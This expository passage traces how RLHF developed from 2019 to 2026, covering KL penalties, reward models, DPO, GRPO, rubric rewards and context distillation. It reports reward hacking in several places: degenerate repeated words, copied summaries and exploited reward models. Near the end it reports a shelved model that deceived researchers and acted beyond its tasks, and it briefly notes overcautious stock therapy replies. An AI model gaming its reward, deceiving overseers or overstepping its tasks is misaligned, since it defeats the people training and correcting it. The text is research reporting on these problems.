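R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

The second term is the KL penalty, and the best possible model under this reward is the tilted distribution. With β = 0.1, a text loses one point if the trained model makes it 22,000 times as probable as the original model did. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores so that one point is one standard deviation of the reward on the original model's text.

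They also tried training without the penalty, using a classifier of Amazon reviews in place of human judgment. The model continued one opening after another with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text a 99.97 per cent probability of being positive. Adding a bonus for variety produced different gibberish. Korbak and colleagues later explained why training on reward alone should make a model write one text over and over, as this one nearly did.

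The KL penalty keeps text fluent but does not correct a bad reward, as a bug in the code showed. The bug flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced nonsense, but it also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

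### A summarizer that copied

The quality of a summary is harder to judge than cheerfulness. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human choices for each of the two tasks. They collected these choices online, meaning that labelers judged summaries from the latest version of the model as training continued. The table shows how often labelers preferred the tuned model's summaries to the alternatives.

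| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without tuning | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model's easy win over the human summaries is less impressive because it copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. It often copied the opening words of a Reddit post, but almost never when the post began with a greeting such as "hi". Untuned GPT-2 also skipped greetings, so this may not have come from human feedback.

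Copying kept the summaries mostly accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model and found that 26 of the tuned model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For the model trained to imitate human summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, because it paraphrased badly and often mixed up names. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so copying may simply have been the easiest way for the model to be accurate.

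Ziegler and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete, because labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a text to the human summary, 97 per cent of the time for Reddit posts. They concluded that the labelers were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind. A labeler can work fast by looking mainly for copied sentences, which are quick to check. Online data collection made it hard to catch such labelers before their choices entered the training data.

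The agreement rates support this. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61 per cent of the time, two labelers 46 per cent, and a researcher and a labeler 38 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. Labelers thus seem to have agreed with one another more than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a shortcut, although the 38 per cent figure has a margin of error of 5 points.

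### What the 2019 results pointed to

The most promising result from Ziegler and colleagues came from comparing two models trained with the same method, one on human choices and the other on the Amazon review classifier. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices 77 per cent of the time. A reward learned from a few thousand choices was therefore better than the kind of ready-made score that most methods of the period relied on, and in principle it could be learned for anything that people can compare.

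The copying was encouraging in one respect, since it showed that training had taught the model to produce what labelers rewarded. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the problem was the target rather than the approximation, and better data can correct the target.

There were also good reasons for doubt. The same pool of labelers supplied the training data and judged the results, so a mistake they shared would not show up in the win rate. More data did not reliably help. In 60 per cent of cases, labelers preferred a Reddit summarizer trained on 30,000 choices to the one trained on 60,000. On ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with human summaries, the tuned models did worse than the models trained by imitation. The online system was complicated and hard to debug. That same year, PPLM, which was much simpler to set up, beat a small public version of the cheerful model. All the human-trained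 models were the same size, so nobody could tell whether a larger model would do better or just get better at exploiting the labelers' habits.

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of the data. They planned to collect labels in batches, finishing each batch before training on it.

### Better labels and larger models

Stiennon and colleagues carried out this plan in 2020 with GPT-3-style models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They sent labelers large batches of comparisons and retrained the models between batches. They also trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labelers now chose between two summaries, so chance agreement was 50 per cent. They agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent). Labelers and researchers no longer seemed to be judging different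 things, although the different chance rate means these figures are not comparable with those from 2019.

With two options, the reward model's loss becomes

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

where σ again turns a number into a probability. A lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance that a labeler will prefer that summary.

People preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate those users, the figure was 43 per cent. People preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time, even after a correction for length. Its summaries tended to be longer, which had added about 5 points to its uncorrected score. The model also wrote good summaries of news articles, although its feedback covered only summaries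 of Reddit posts.

The new project also showed that the labelers of 2019 had been partly right. Stiennon and colleagues again found that people preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked by hand. The reference summaries for the news articles were apparently weak. On Reddit posts, though, simple copying now did poorly, so the earlier preference for copied Reddit text was a labelling problem.

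It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better labels, because the models were also larger, the researchers had filtered the posts, and reinforcement learning now started from a model that already imitated human summaries. A fairer test of human preferences would also have included a model trained to imitate high-quality summaries that cost as much to collect as the preference labels. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford this after thousands of hours of labelling.

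"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" tested how far the reward model could be trusted by training summarizers with progressively weaker KL penalties and having people judge the results. As the penalty weakened, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, even as the predicted scores kept rising. Besides keeping text fluent, the penalty therefore keeps the model close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained to score.

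Larger reward models predicted human preferences more accurately. Across seven sizes from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, each doubling in size added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, and each doubling of the training data added about 1.1. The largest model was just over six doublings bigger than the smallest, which amounts to a gain of roughly 11 points. A bias toward longer summaries remained, however. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the shorter version higher only 63 per cent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76 per cent of the time.

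### Learning to rank and learning to imitate

Comparisons are harder to use than examples of good writing, so it matters whether a model learns more from them. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested this at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, using seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each training example was a pair of texts, one better than the other. A preference model learned to score the better text higher, using the same loss as the summarization project. An imitation model of the same size learned only to write the better text. For most tasks, the researchers tested whether each model could pick the better text in new pairs, counting the text with the higher probability per token as the imitation model's choice.

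Preference models did much better than imitation models on three tasks that involved degrees of quality: ranking summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and judging which of two situations is more pleasant. Their lead on these tasks generally grew with model size. They had little or no advantage at any size on six tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as judging whether computer code passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable.

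Askell and colleagues give an intuitive reason why preference models outperform imitation learning more on some tasks than on others. When quality comes in degrees, a model trained by imitation must either learn from only the very best texts, which are few, or copy many mediocre ones. A preference model can learn from the whole range. On binary tasks, every correct answer is a good example, so imitation does nearly as well.

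The result fits the history of RLHF well, since helpfulness and the quality of a summary are matters of degree. But the experiment included only three ranked tasks, and the boundary between the groups is debatable. Code, for example, either passes its tests or fails, but it can also be more or less well written. The imitation models were also unusually strong on code because they had already trained on a lot of Python, which may be why Cobbe and colleagues, who worked with much less data, got more from their mathematics verifiers. The experiment also measured only how well models judge text. Askell and colleagues expected models' writing to improve along with their judgment under reinforcement learning, but did not test this.

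They also trained preference models on public data, such as votes on Stack Exchange answers, before training them on the task itself. With only 500 pairs of task data, this extra stage clearly helped models above about a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones.

### From summaries to instructions

Ouyang and colleagues extended the summarization recipe to almost anything that a customer might ask of GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors and used prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted, along with some that the contractors wrote. Training again had three stages:

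1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. PPO trained the imitation model against the reward model on 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation model.

Ranking saves labor because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. These overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled comparisons from different prompts together. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

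OpenAI trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. It used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. GPT-3 did better when its prompt included worked examples, which two of the researchers had competed to write, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time. To avoid the circular evaluation of 2019, Ouyang and colleagues also recruited evaluators who had supplied no training data. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks that required answers to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

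The training also carried over to requests that the contractors had rarely or never covered. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English, but InstructGPT could write a story in French about a time-travelling frog, while GPT-3 only produced more story prompts. There is little reason to expect this kind of generalization from training on a narrow skill like cheerful writing.

InstructGPT still reflected its contractors' habits, as the copying summarizer had. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The model also followed harmful requests, because contractors had put helpfulness first during training. Compared with GPT-3, it wrote about 25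 per cent less toxic text when asked to be respectful, no less without that request, and much more when asked to be toxic.

Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3 itself, or less than 2 per cent. But the training also imposed an alignment tax: scores fell on reading comprehension, translation and some other standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the tax by mixing ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning, so that the model maximized

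average of [ r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) ] + γ · average of log π(text)

where π₀ is the imitation model, the second average runs over the kind of text that GPT-3 first trained on, and γ sets its weight. This worked better than a stronger KL penalty, which lowered the reward without fully restoring the lost abilities. The model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

### A tax that reversed with size

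Anthropic's first large RLHF study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), found that the alignment tax could turn into a gain. Crowdworkers chatted with models and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply, which training treated as the worse one. Bai and colleagues used these choices to train models of the same seven sizes as in the 2021 study.

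They then compared each model with its version before RLHF on seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and language. In zero-shot testing, where the models see no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average score of the small models and raised that of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The large models improved on every test except a trivia test. RLHF also made small models worse at Python programming and large models better, even though the feedback included hardly any code.

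Bai and colleagues put the size below which RLHF makes a model less capable at about 10 billion parameters. In a footnote, they warn that research on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models." The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 was far smaller, with 774 million parameters. If they had tested its capabilities, they would probably have found that RLHF reduced them, and they would have had no reason to expect a different result from a larger model.

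The large models' modest gain probably reflects better understanding of the request more than new knowledge. When the prompt included worked examples, RLHF made little difference to the large models' average score. On the programming test, a prompt with a few sample conversations improved the original 52-billion-parameter model slightly more than RLHF did.

Size may not be the only reason that small models lost ability. Bai and colleagues point out in another footnote that nearly all the feedback was on text written by 52-billion-parameter models. Small models write differently, so the preference model was scoring unfamiliar text, and training was less stable. Feedback on the small models' own replies might have harmed them less. The experiment therefore shows that this recipe affects small and large models differently, but it leaves open whether training on human feedback must always reduce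 a small model's ability.

Larger preference models had other advantages. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, since refusing every request is harmless but useless. When Bai and colleagues made each harmlessness comparison count ten times as much, the smallest preference model lost 7.4 per cent in accuracy on helpfulness, while the largest lost 1.5. Larger preference models were also harder to exploit. To measure this, the researchers trained separate preference models on two halves of the data, used one as the reward and checked the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged, as the language model raised its score on the first without improving on the second.

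These successes complicate the lesson about label quality. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent in the summarization project. They had selected workers for the quality of their writing and relied on a large and varied set of conversations. Careful supervision of labelers was evidently not the only way to fix the problem of 2019. The Anthropic models still learned some unwanted habits. Early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, because a cautious stock reply was enough to score well on harmlessness.

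The two laboratories reported different results on the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI needed to mix ordinary text into training to protect the performance of models of up to 175 billion parameters, while Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did without it at 13 and 52 billion. The choice of tests may partly explain this, since Anthropic's seven did not include translation or the reading tests on which InstructGPT lost most. But on HellaSwag, a common-sense test that both teams used, OpenAI's models got worse without the added text, while Anthropic's large models got better. The teams also used different feedback, reward models and starting points, so the published results cannot isolate the cause.

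## What became of each part of the reinforcement learning recipe

The recipe that Ziegler and colleagues tried on GPT-2 has four parts that a developer can change separately: the PPO algorithm, the KL penalty, the reward model and the human choices that train it. By 2026, each part had been replaced or removed by at least some developers, though most of the evidence for this comes from open recipes.

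### Two ways around PPO

PPO usually requires running three networks besides the model being trained: the original model for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a value network that estimates what score to expect. The model being trained also has to keep writing new text throughout training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that needs none of this except the original model.

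Their method, DPO, starts from the tilted distribution. If Z(x) is the sum that rescales it for a prompt x, then

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Solving this for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, but a reward model's loss, −log σ(r_preferred − r_other), depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss for the language model itself. If y₁ is the answer that people preferred and y₂ the other one,

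loss = −log σ( β log(π(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x)) )

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49 if the preferred answer becomes ten times as probable as before and the other a tenth as probable. Training needs only a fixed set of comparisons and the two models' probabilities for the answers in it.

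Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO keeps the KL penalty, which enters through the original model ρ. DPO is therefore a clear example of what Korbak and colleagues' theory allows, a new algorithm with the same target as the old one. One drawback is that the model learns from answers collected beforehand, so it gets no feedback on the new answers it begins to write unless the developer collects fresh comparisons and trains again.

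GRPO keeps the reinforcement learning and drops only the value network. DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 for training on mathematics, and Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, describe it as often seen as PPO's successor as the most widely adopted algorithm of its kind. The average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt takes the place of the estimated score. If rᵢ is the reward of answer i, its advantage is

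Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it in the wrong ones. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

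Much of PPO is still in use, including its clipping rule. With the usual limit of 0.2, training gains nothing from making a token more than 1.2 times as probable as it was when the model wrote the answer. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that this holds back rare choices. A token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent in one round, while a token at 90 per cent has a limit of 108 per cent, which has no effect because probabilities stop at 100. In early runs, the model's answers to some questions became nearly identical. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one unchanged. They also kept sampling until every prompt in a batch had both right and wrong answers, so that every prompt contributed to training.

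They tested the changes on AIME, an American mathematics competition, using a 32-billion-parameter base model. Plain GRPO scored 30 per cent. With all the changes it scored 50, slightly better than the 47 DeepSeek had reported for the same base model, and took half as many training steps. The sampling rule, added last, raised the score from 42 to 50. Because they added the changes cumulatively, it is unclear whether the rule would have helped as much on its own.

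### How far a reward model can be pushed

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen people's ratings fall while a reward model's scores kept rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

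Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The constant α measures how quickly optimization raises the score at first, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors offset that gain. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. At d = 4, or 16 nats, the whole gain is gone, even though the score from the reward model being optimized is higher than ever.

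Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. They also found that larger reward models were harder to exploit, and that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model of any size barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model did not exploit the reward model more than a 1.2-billion one did, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. This is mildly reassuring about larger models, but it rests on only two sizes, one five times the other.

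The gold score is also only another model's opinion, so any mistake that the gold model shares with its imitators is invisible in these experiments. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, kept that design but used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and imitators of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, along with the permitted divergence, K, and found that the gain grows roughly as

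√( min( log M, K ) )

The smaller of the two sets the limit. With few comparisons, letting the model move further from its starting point has no benefit and risks over-optimization. Adding comparisons helps very slowly. Under this law, going from a thousand to a million raises the limit by about 41 per cent. The experiments used best-of-n and direct reweighting of answers, so they do not show how closely a full reinforcement learning run would follow this law.

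DPO does not avoid this problem. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall in methods with no separate reward model. This makes sense because the errors come from the comparisons, which DPO also learns from.

### Programs that check the answer

Reward models can fail when a language model is optimized heavily against them, and the obvious remedy is a reward that does not have to be learned. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DAPO* gives a mathematics answer +1 if it equals the known answer and −1 otherwise, and cites the exploitation of reward models as the reason. A program can still mark a correct answer wrong if its format is unusual, so the ByteDance team used a language model to rewrite the problems to have whole-number answers. For example, where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new problem asks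 for a + b + c. For code, the check is a set of tests.

An answer check gives no credit for partly correct answers, so, like rejection sampling, it has trouble with tasks at which a model never succeeds. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, demonstrated this by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. A 7-billion-parameter model that already produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time learned to do so reliably, after some 40 steps without progress, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at 0.5 per cent never did. A model also failed when the researchers first trained the quotation out of it. Rewarding partial matches avoided the problem, but a partial match is much easier to define for a quotation than for a proof.

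A check on the final answer also does not assess the reasoning behind it. Pronesti and colleagues therefore brought back learned preferences as a tie-breaker. Their method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, then orders the answers within each set using a process reward model, which scores the steps of the reasoning. In one of their examples, which has six answers, the one with the highest process score is wrong. Ranking by that score alone would give it the largest possible advantage, +2, but their method gives it −0.4. On medical questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 65.2 per cent, compared with 62.7 for GRPO with the correctness check alone.

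### Written criteria for everything else

A short story or advice about a job offer has no single correct answer to check against. For tasks like these, Ziegler and colleagues would have collected comparisons and trained a scorer on them. Many recent recipes instead use a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for one prompt, and have a language model judge the response against each criterion.

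Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, have one model write the rubric before training starts. Another model then marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and the rubric score is the weighted average of these marks. If criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1 are met, partly met and not met, the rubric score is 4/6, or 0.67. Because separate criteria can miss whether an answer works as a whole, the same model also gives an overall mark out of ten. Small programs check exact requirements such as length. If the answer gets an overall mark of 7 and passes one of two such checks, the reward is the average of 0.67, 0.7 and 0.5, or 0.62.

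This method ranked answers about as well as a trained reward model, without using human comparisons or training a reward model. With a 35-billion-parameter judge, it scored 85.1 on one standard test of reward models and 91.1 on another, compared with 84.1 and 92.8 for a trained 8-billion-parameter reward model.

When used as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the model's creative writing score from 59.4 to 79.8. That gain may be overstated, because a language model also grades the creative writing test, and a grader's preferences can carry over from training to testing, as the labelers' habits did in 2019. The gains were 3.1 and 6.5 points on two tests of following exact instructions, which are graded by programs. Weng and colleagues also cite technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that developers use rubrics and similar rewards at large scale.

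Reinforcement learning can also train the judge. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, whereas the reward model of 2019 scored an answer without written reasoning. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one to write rubrics and one to judge by them. They used GRPO to train the models in alternation, rewarding both when the verdict matched a recorded preference. Because judges tend to favor whichever answer comes first, the researchers asked for a verdict in both orders. When they used the judge to make training pairs for DPO, they kept only the pairs where the two verdicts agreed.

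### When the KL penalty is worth keeping

*DAPO* removes the KL penalty. It argues that the penalty suits RLHF, where the aim is to adjust behavior without moving far from the initial model, but that a model learning to reason at length has to move far. *UloRL* (2025), another recipe for long reasoning, also removes the penalty. This is safer than it would have been in 2019 because the reward now depends on matching the correct answer to a mathematics problem, which a model can't do by repeating words, whereas repeated words could earn a high score from the 2019 classifier.

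It is hard to tell how much the removal helped, because *DAPO*'s table of the changes that raised accuracy from 30 to 50 per cent does not list it separately.

An older result suggests that the penalty did less than people assumed, even with a learned reward. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, and the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. They switched it off for the rest of their reinforcement learning experiments, but warned that this finding might depend heavily on their settings. Even without the penalty, PPO's limits on each update slowed the model's drift.

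Removing the penalty can reduce the variety of a model's answers, though the usual penalty doesn't protect variety very well either. Suppose a model solves a type of problem half the time by algebra and half the time by geometry, and training reduces geometry to one attempt in a million. The usual KL divergence averages over what the new model writes, which is nearly all algebra, so it comes to 0.69 nats and can't exceed that however rare geometry gets. Averaging over what the original model wrote gives 6.2 nats, and this value keeps growing as geometry disappears. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) argues for measures of this second kind to keep a model's answers from becoming too alike.

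Many recipes still use the ordinary penalty. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) sets its coefficient to 0.1, and *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, sets it to 0.01. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point. All three rely on a language model's judgment for at least part of the reward, where one would expect the penalty to be most useful. But *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), which trains on mathematics and code, also uses a penalty, of 0.04. Aouad and colleagues call a limit on divergence the "consensus recipe" against over-optimization, which is fair for learned rewards but too strong for checked ones.

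### Where the human labels went

Anthropic's constitutional AI, from December 2022, was the first large step away from human comparisons. In the first stage, a model answers harmful requests, critiques each answer against a written principle, and revises it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the revised answers. In the second stage, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human comparisons about harmlessness in training the preference model, but people still supply the comparisons about helpfulness. The rest of the recipe is ordinary RLHF.

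Learning from such choices is called AI feedback. Rafailov and colleagues describe the human contribution as weak supervision in the form of a text rubric. The rubrics of 2026 look closely related, but they contain criteria for one prompt instead of principles for all prompts. Rafailov and colleagues also note that the models that supply the labels were themselves trained with human feedback, so human judgment still influences the labels indirectly.

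In other recipes, people still compare answers, but their choices train the judge instead of scoring the model directly. Xu, Liu and colleagues used preference data this way, and so does *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on emotional support. There, a model that writes rubrics gets a higher reward when its rubric favors the reply people preferred.

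The large developers' practices are harder to establish. Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", so people there were still choosing between answers in 2026. Anthropic also reports that it used training data generated by other models and aimed post-training at the values in Claude's constitution. The card's short account of the training process doesn't mention AI feedback or name any algorithm, and it doesn't indicate how many human choices went into the model compared with machine-made ones.

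### One technique or an outline

| Component | Form in 2019 | Form in 2025 and 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | Sample answers, score them, make the better ones more probable | The same in GRPO; DPO learns from stored pairs | Kept |
| Optimizer | PPO with an estimate of the expected score | GRPO and its variants, which keep PPO's clipping; DPO | Kept in part |
| KL penalty | Subtracted from the reward | A separate term in GRPO, built into DPO, absent from *DAPO* and *UloRL* | Kept in part |
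| Reward model | A copy of GPT-2 that outputs one number | Answer checks for mathematics and code; rubrics, judges and trained scorers elsewhere | Kept in part |
| Human labels | People choose the best of four continuations | People still choose between answers, alongside AI feedback and written criteria | Kept in part |

One can read this table as the history of a single technique that survived. Clay and colleagues' introduction to the subject, from August 2026, still defines the goal as the average reward minus the KL divergence from a reference model, which is what Ziegler and colleagues maximized. DPO optimizes the same objective by a different method, and GRPO is PPO with a way of estimating the expected score that takes less compute. Ready-made rewards were already in use in 2019, when one model learned from a classifier of Amazon reviews.

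The opposite reading is that only the outline survived. In a *DAPO* run, as in the 2019 experiment, a model writes, something scores the writing and training reinforces what scored well, but this describes reinforcement learning in general, which is decades older. The run has no human comparisons, reward model, KL penalty or value network. On this view, the distinctive idea of RLHF was to learn the reward from human choices, and training on mathematics and code has dropped it.

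The second reading seems right for mathematics and code but wrong for most of what people ask a chatbot. Where no program can check the answer, the reward still comes from people's preferences, through a trained scorer, a judge that learned from comparisons or a list of principles that people wrote. The 2019 paper's claim that people can teach a model things they cannot write a program for has held up better than its method for doing so. Overall, the recipe counts as partly kept.

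### A model that fell short

These improvements do not guarantee a model that its developer is willing to release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model was supposed to handle more complex work with less human help. In internal tests, it did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, as Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report.

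The reports do not describe how OpenAI trained the model, so it is unclear whether the reward, the data or something else was at fault. But OpenAI had been developing this recipe for seven years, longer than anyone else, and could choose among all its later versions. Its model still failed pre-release tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions, and the second of these is close to what InstructGPT was built to do.

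## Prompts, context distillation and instruction tuning

Developers could also get a model to do what people ask without reinforcement learning. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic got a base model to act as an assistant by putting sample conversations before the user's message. The same year, researchers at Google fine-tuned a model on ordinary datasets they had rephrased as instructions. Both methods were much simpler than RLHF, and they help explain why developers stopped steering models token by token.

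### Fourteen invented conversations

A base model given a transcript of a helpful assistant will continue it in the same style. Askell and colleagues tested this in the same study that compared preference models with imitation. For the prompt, two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They wrote it before they had any tests to tune it for, then tried it on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

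For one test, the researchers wrote about 200 pairs of responses covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behavior, and checked whether each model favored the better response. The prompt improved the results, especially for larger models. It even improved the harmlessness scores, although the assistant never refuses a dangerous request in the prompt's 14 example conversations. The larger models apparently inferred a general character from the examples.

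The prompt also reduced toxicity. Larger models wrote more toxic text than small ones without the prompt, but less with it. However, only the prompted models were also explicitly asked to complete each sentence in a non-toxic way, so the reduction cannot be attributed entirely to the conversations in the prompt. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that methods designed to reduce toxicity could reduce it much further.

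A single prompt covered politeness, accuracy and harmlessness at once, whereas GeDi needed a guide model trained for each attribute. Once instruction tuning had made models better at following requests, prompting also beat weighted decoding on style in the ConGenBench tests.

### What the prompt cost

The prompt clearly lowered small models' scores on two tests of writing Python functions, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it. Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confused the small models. The large models may have improved partly because of the test's wording. In the prompted version, the assistant introduces its code by claiming to have tested it and to know that it is correct, and a model may write better code after such a claim.

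But the prompt slightly lowered scores on Lambada, which asks a model for the last word of a passage, and the drop was similar across model sizes. Changing the punctuation and spacing of the passages had a much larger effect. The prompt could therefore help a large model on coding and slightly hurt it on Lambada, so the coding result alone does not show that large models have no alignment tax.

Most of the prompt's 14 conversations may have been unnecessary. Contractors preferred responses from the full prompt to those from a single sample conversation only 56 per cent of the time at 13 billion parameters and 53 per cent at 52 billion. But the test could easily have missed real differences, because the contractors also preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one only 55 per cent of the time. Askell and colleagues blamed this weak preference on the contractors having little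 training and an incentive to finish quickly.

### Keeping the effect without the prompt

A long prompt takes up space and computation. These models could process 8,192 tokens at once, and the prompt left room for only about 1,500. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would with it. If C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training, the loss is

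L(θ) = KL( p₀(X|C), p_θ(X) )

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point in the text. The original model, which has the prompt in its context, assigns them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and the model in training, which doesn't, assigns them 50 per cent each. The loss at that point is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It falls to zero when the model in training also assigns them 80 and 20 per cent.

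Fine-tuning the model on the text of the prompt is simpler than context distillation but has a different effect. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning a model on the same list teaches it to produce similar lists, which doesn't make it likely to start a new text with 64. Likewise, fine-tuning on the 14 conversations makes the model more likely to produce such conversations, while context distillation trains it to write as if they were in its prompt.

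Context distillation did better than fine-tuning on the 200 pairs, but its lead shrank considerably when the researchers also gave both models a short prompt. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost some of the prompt's benefit.

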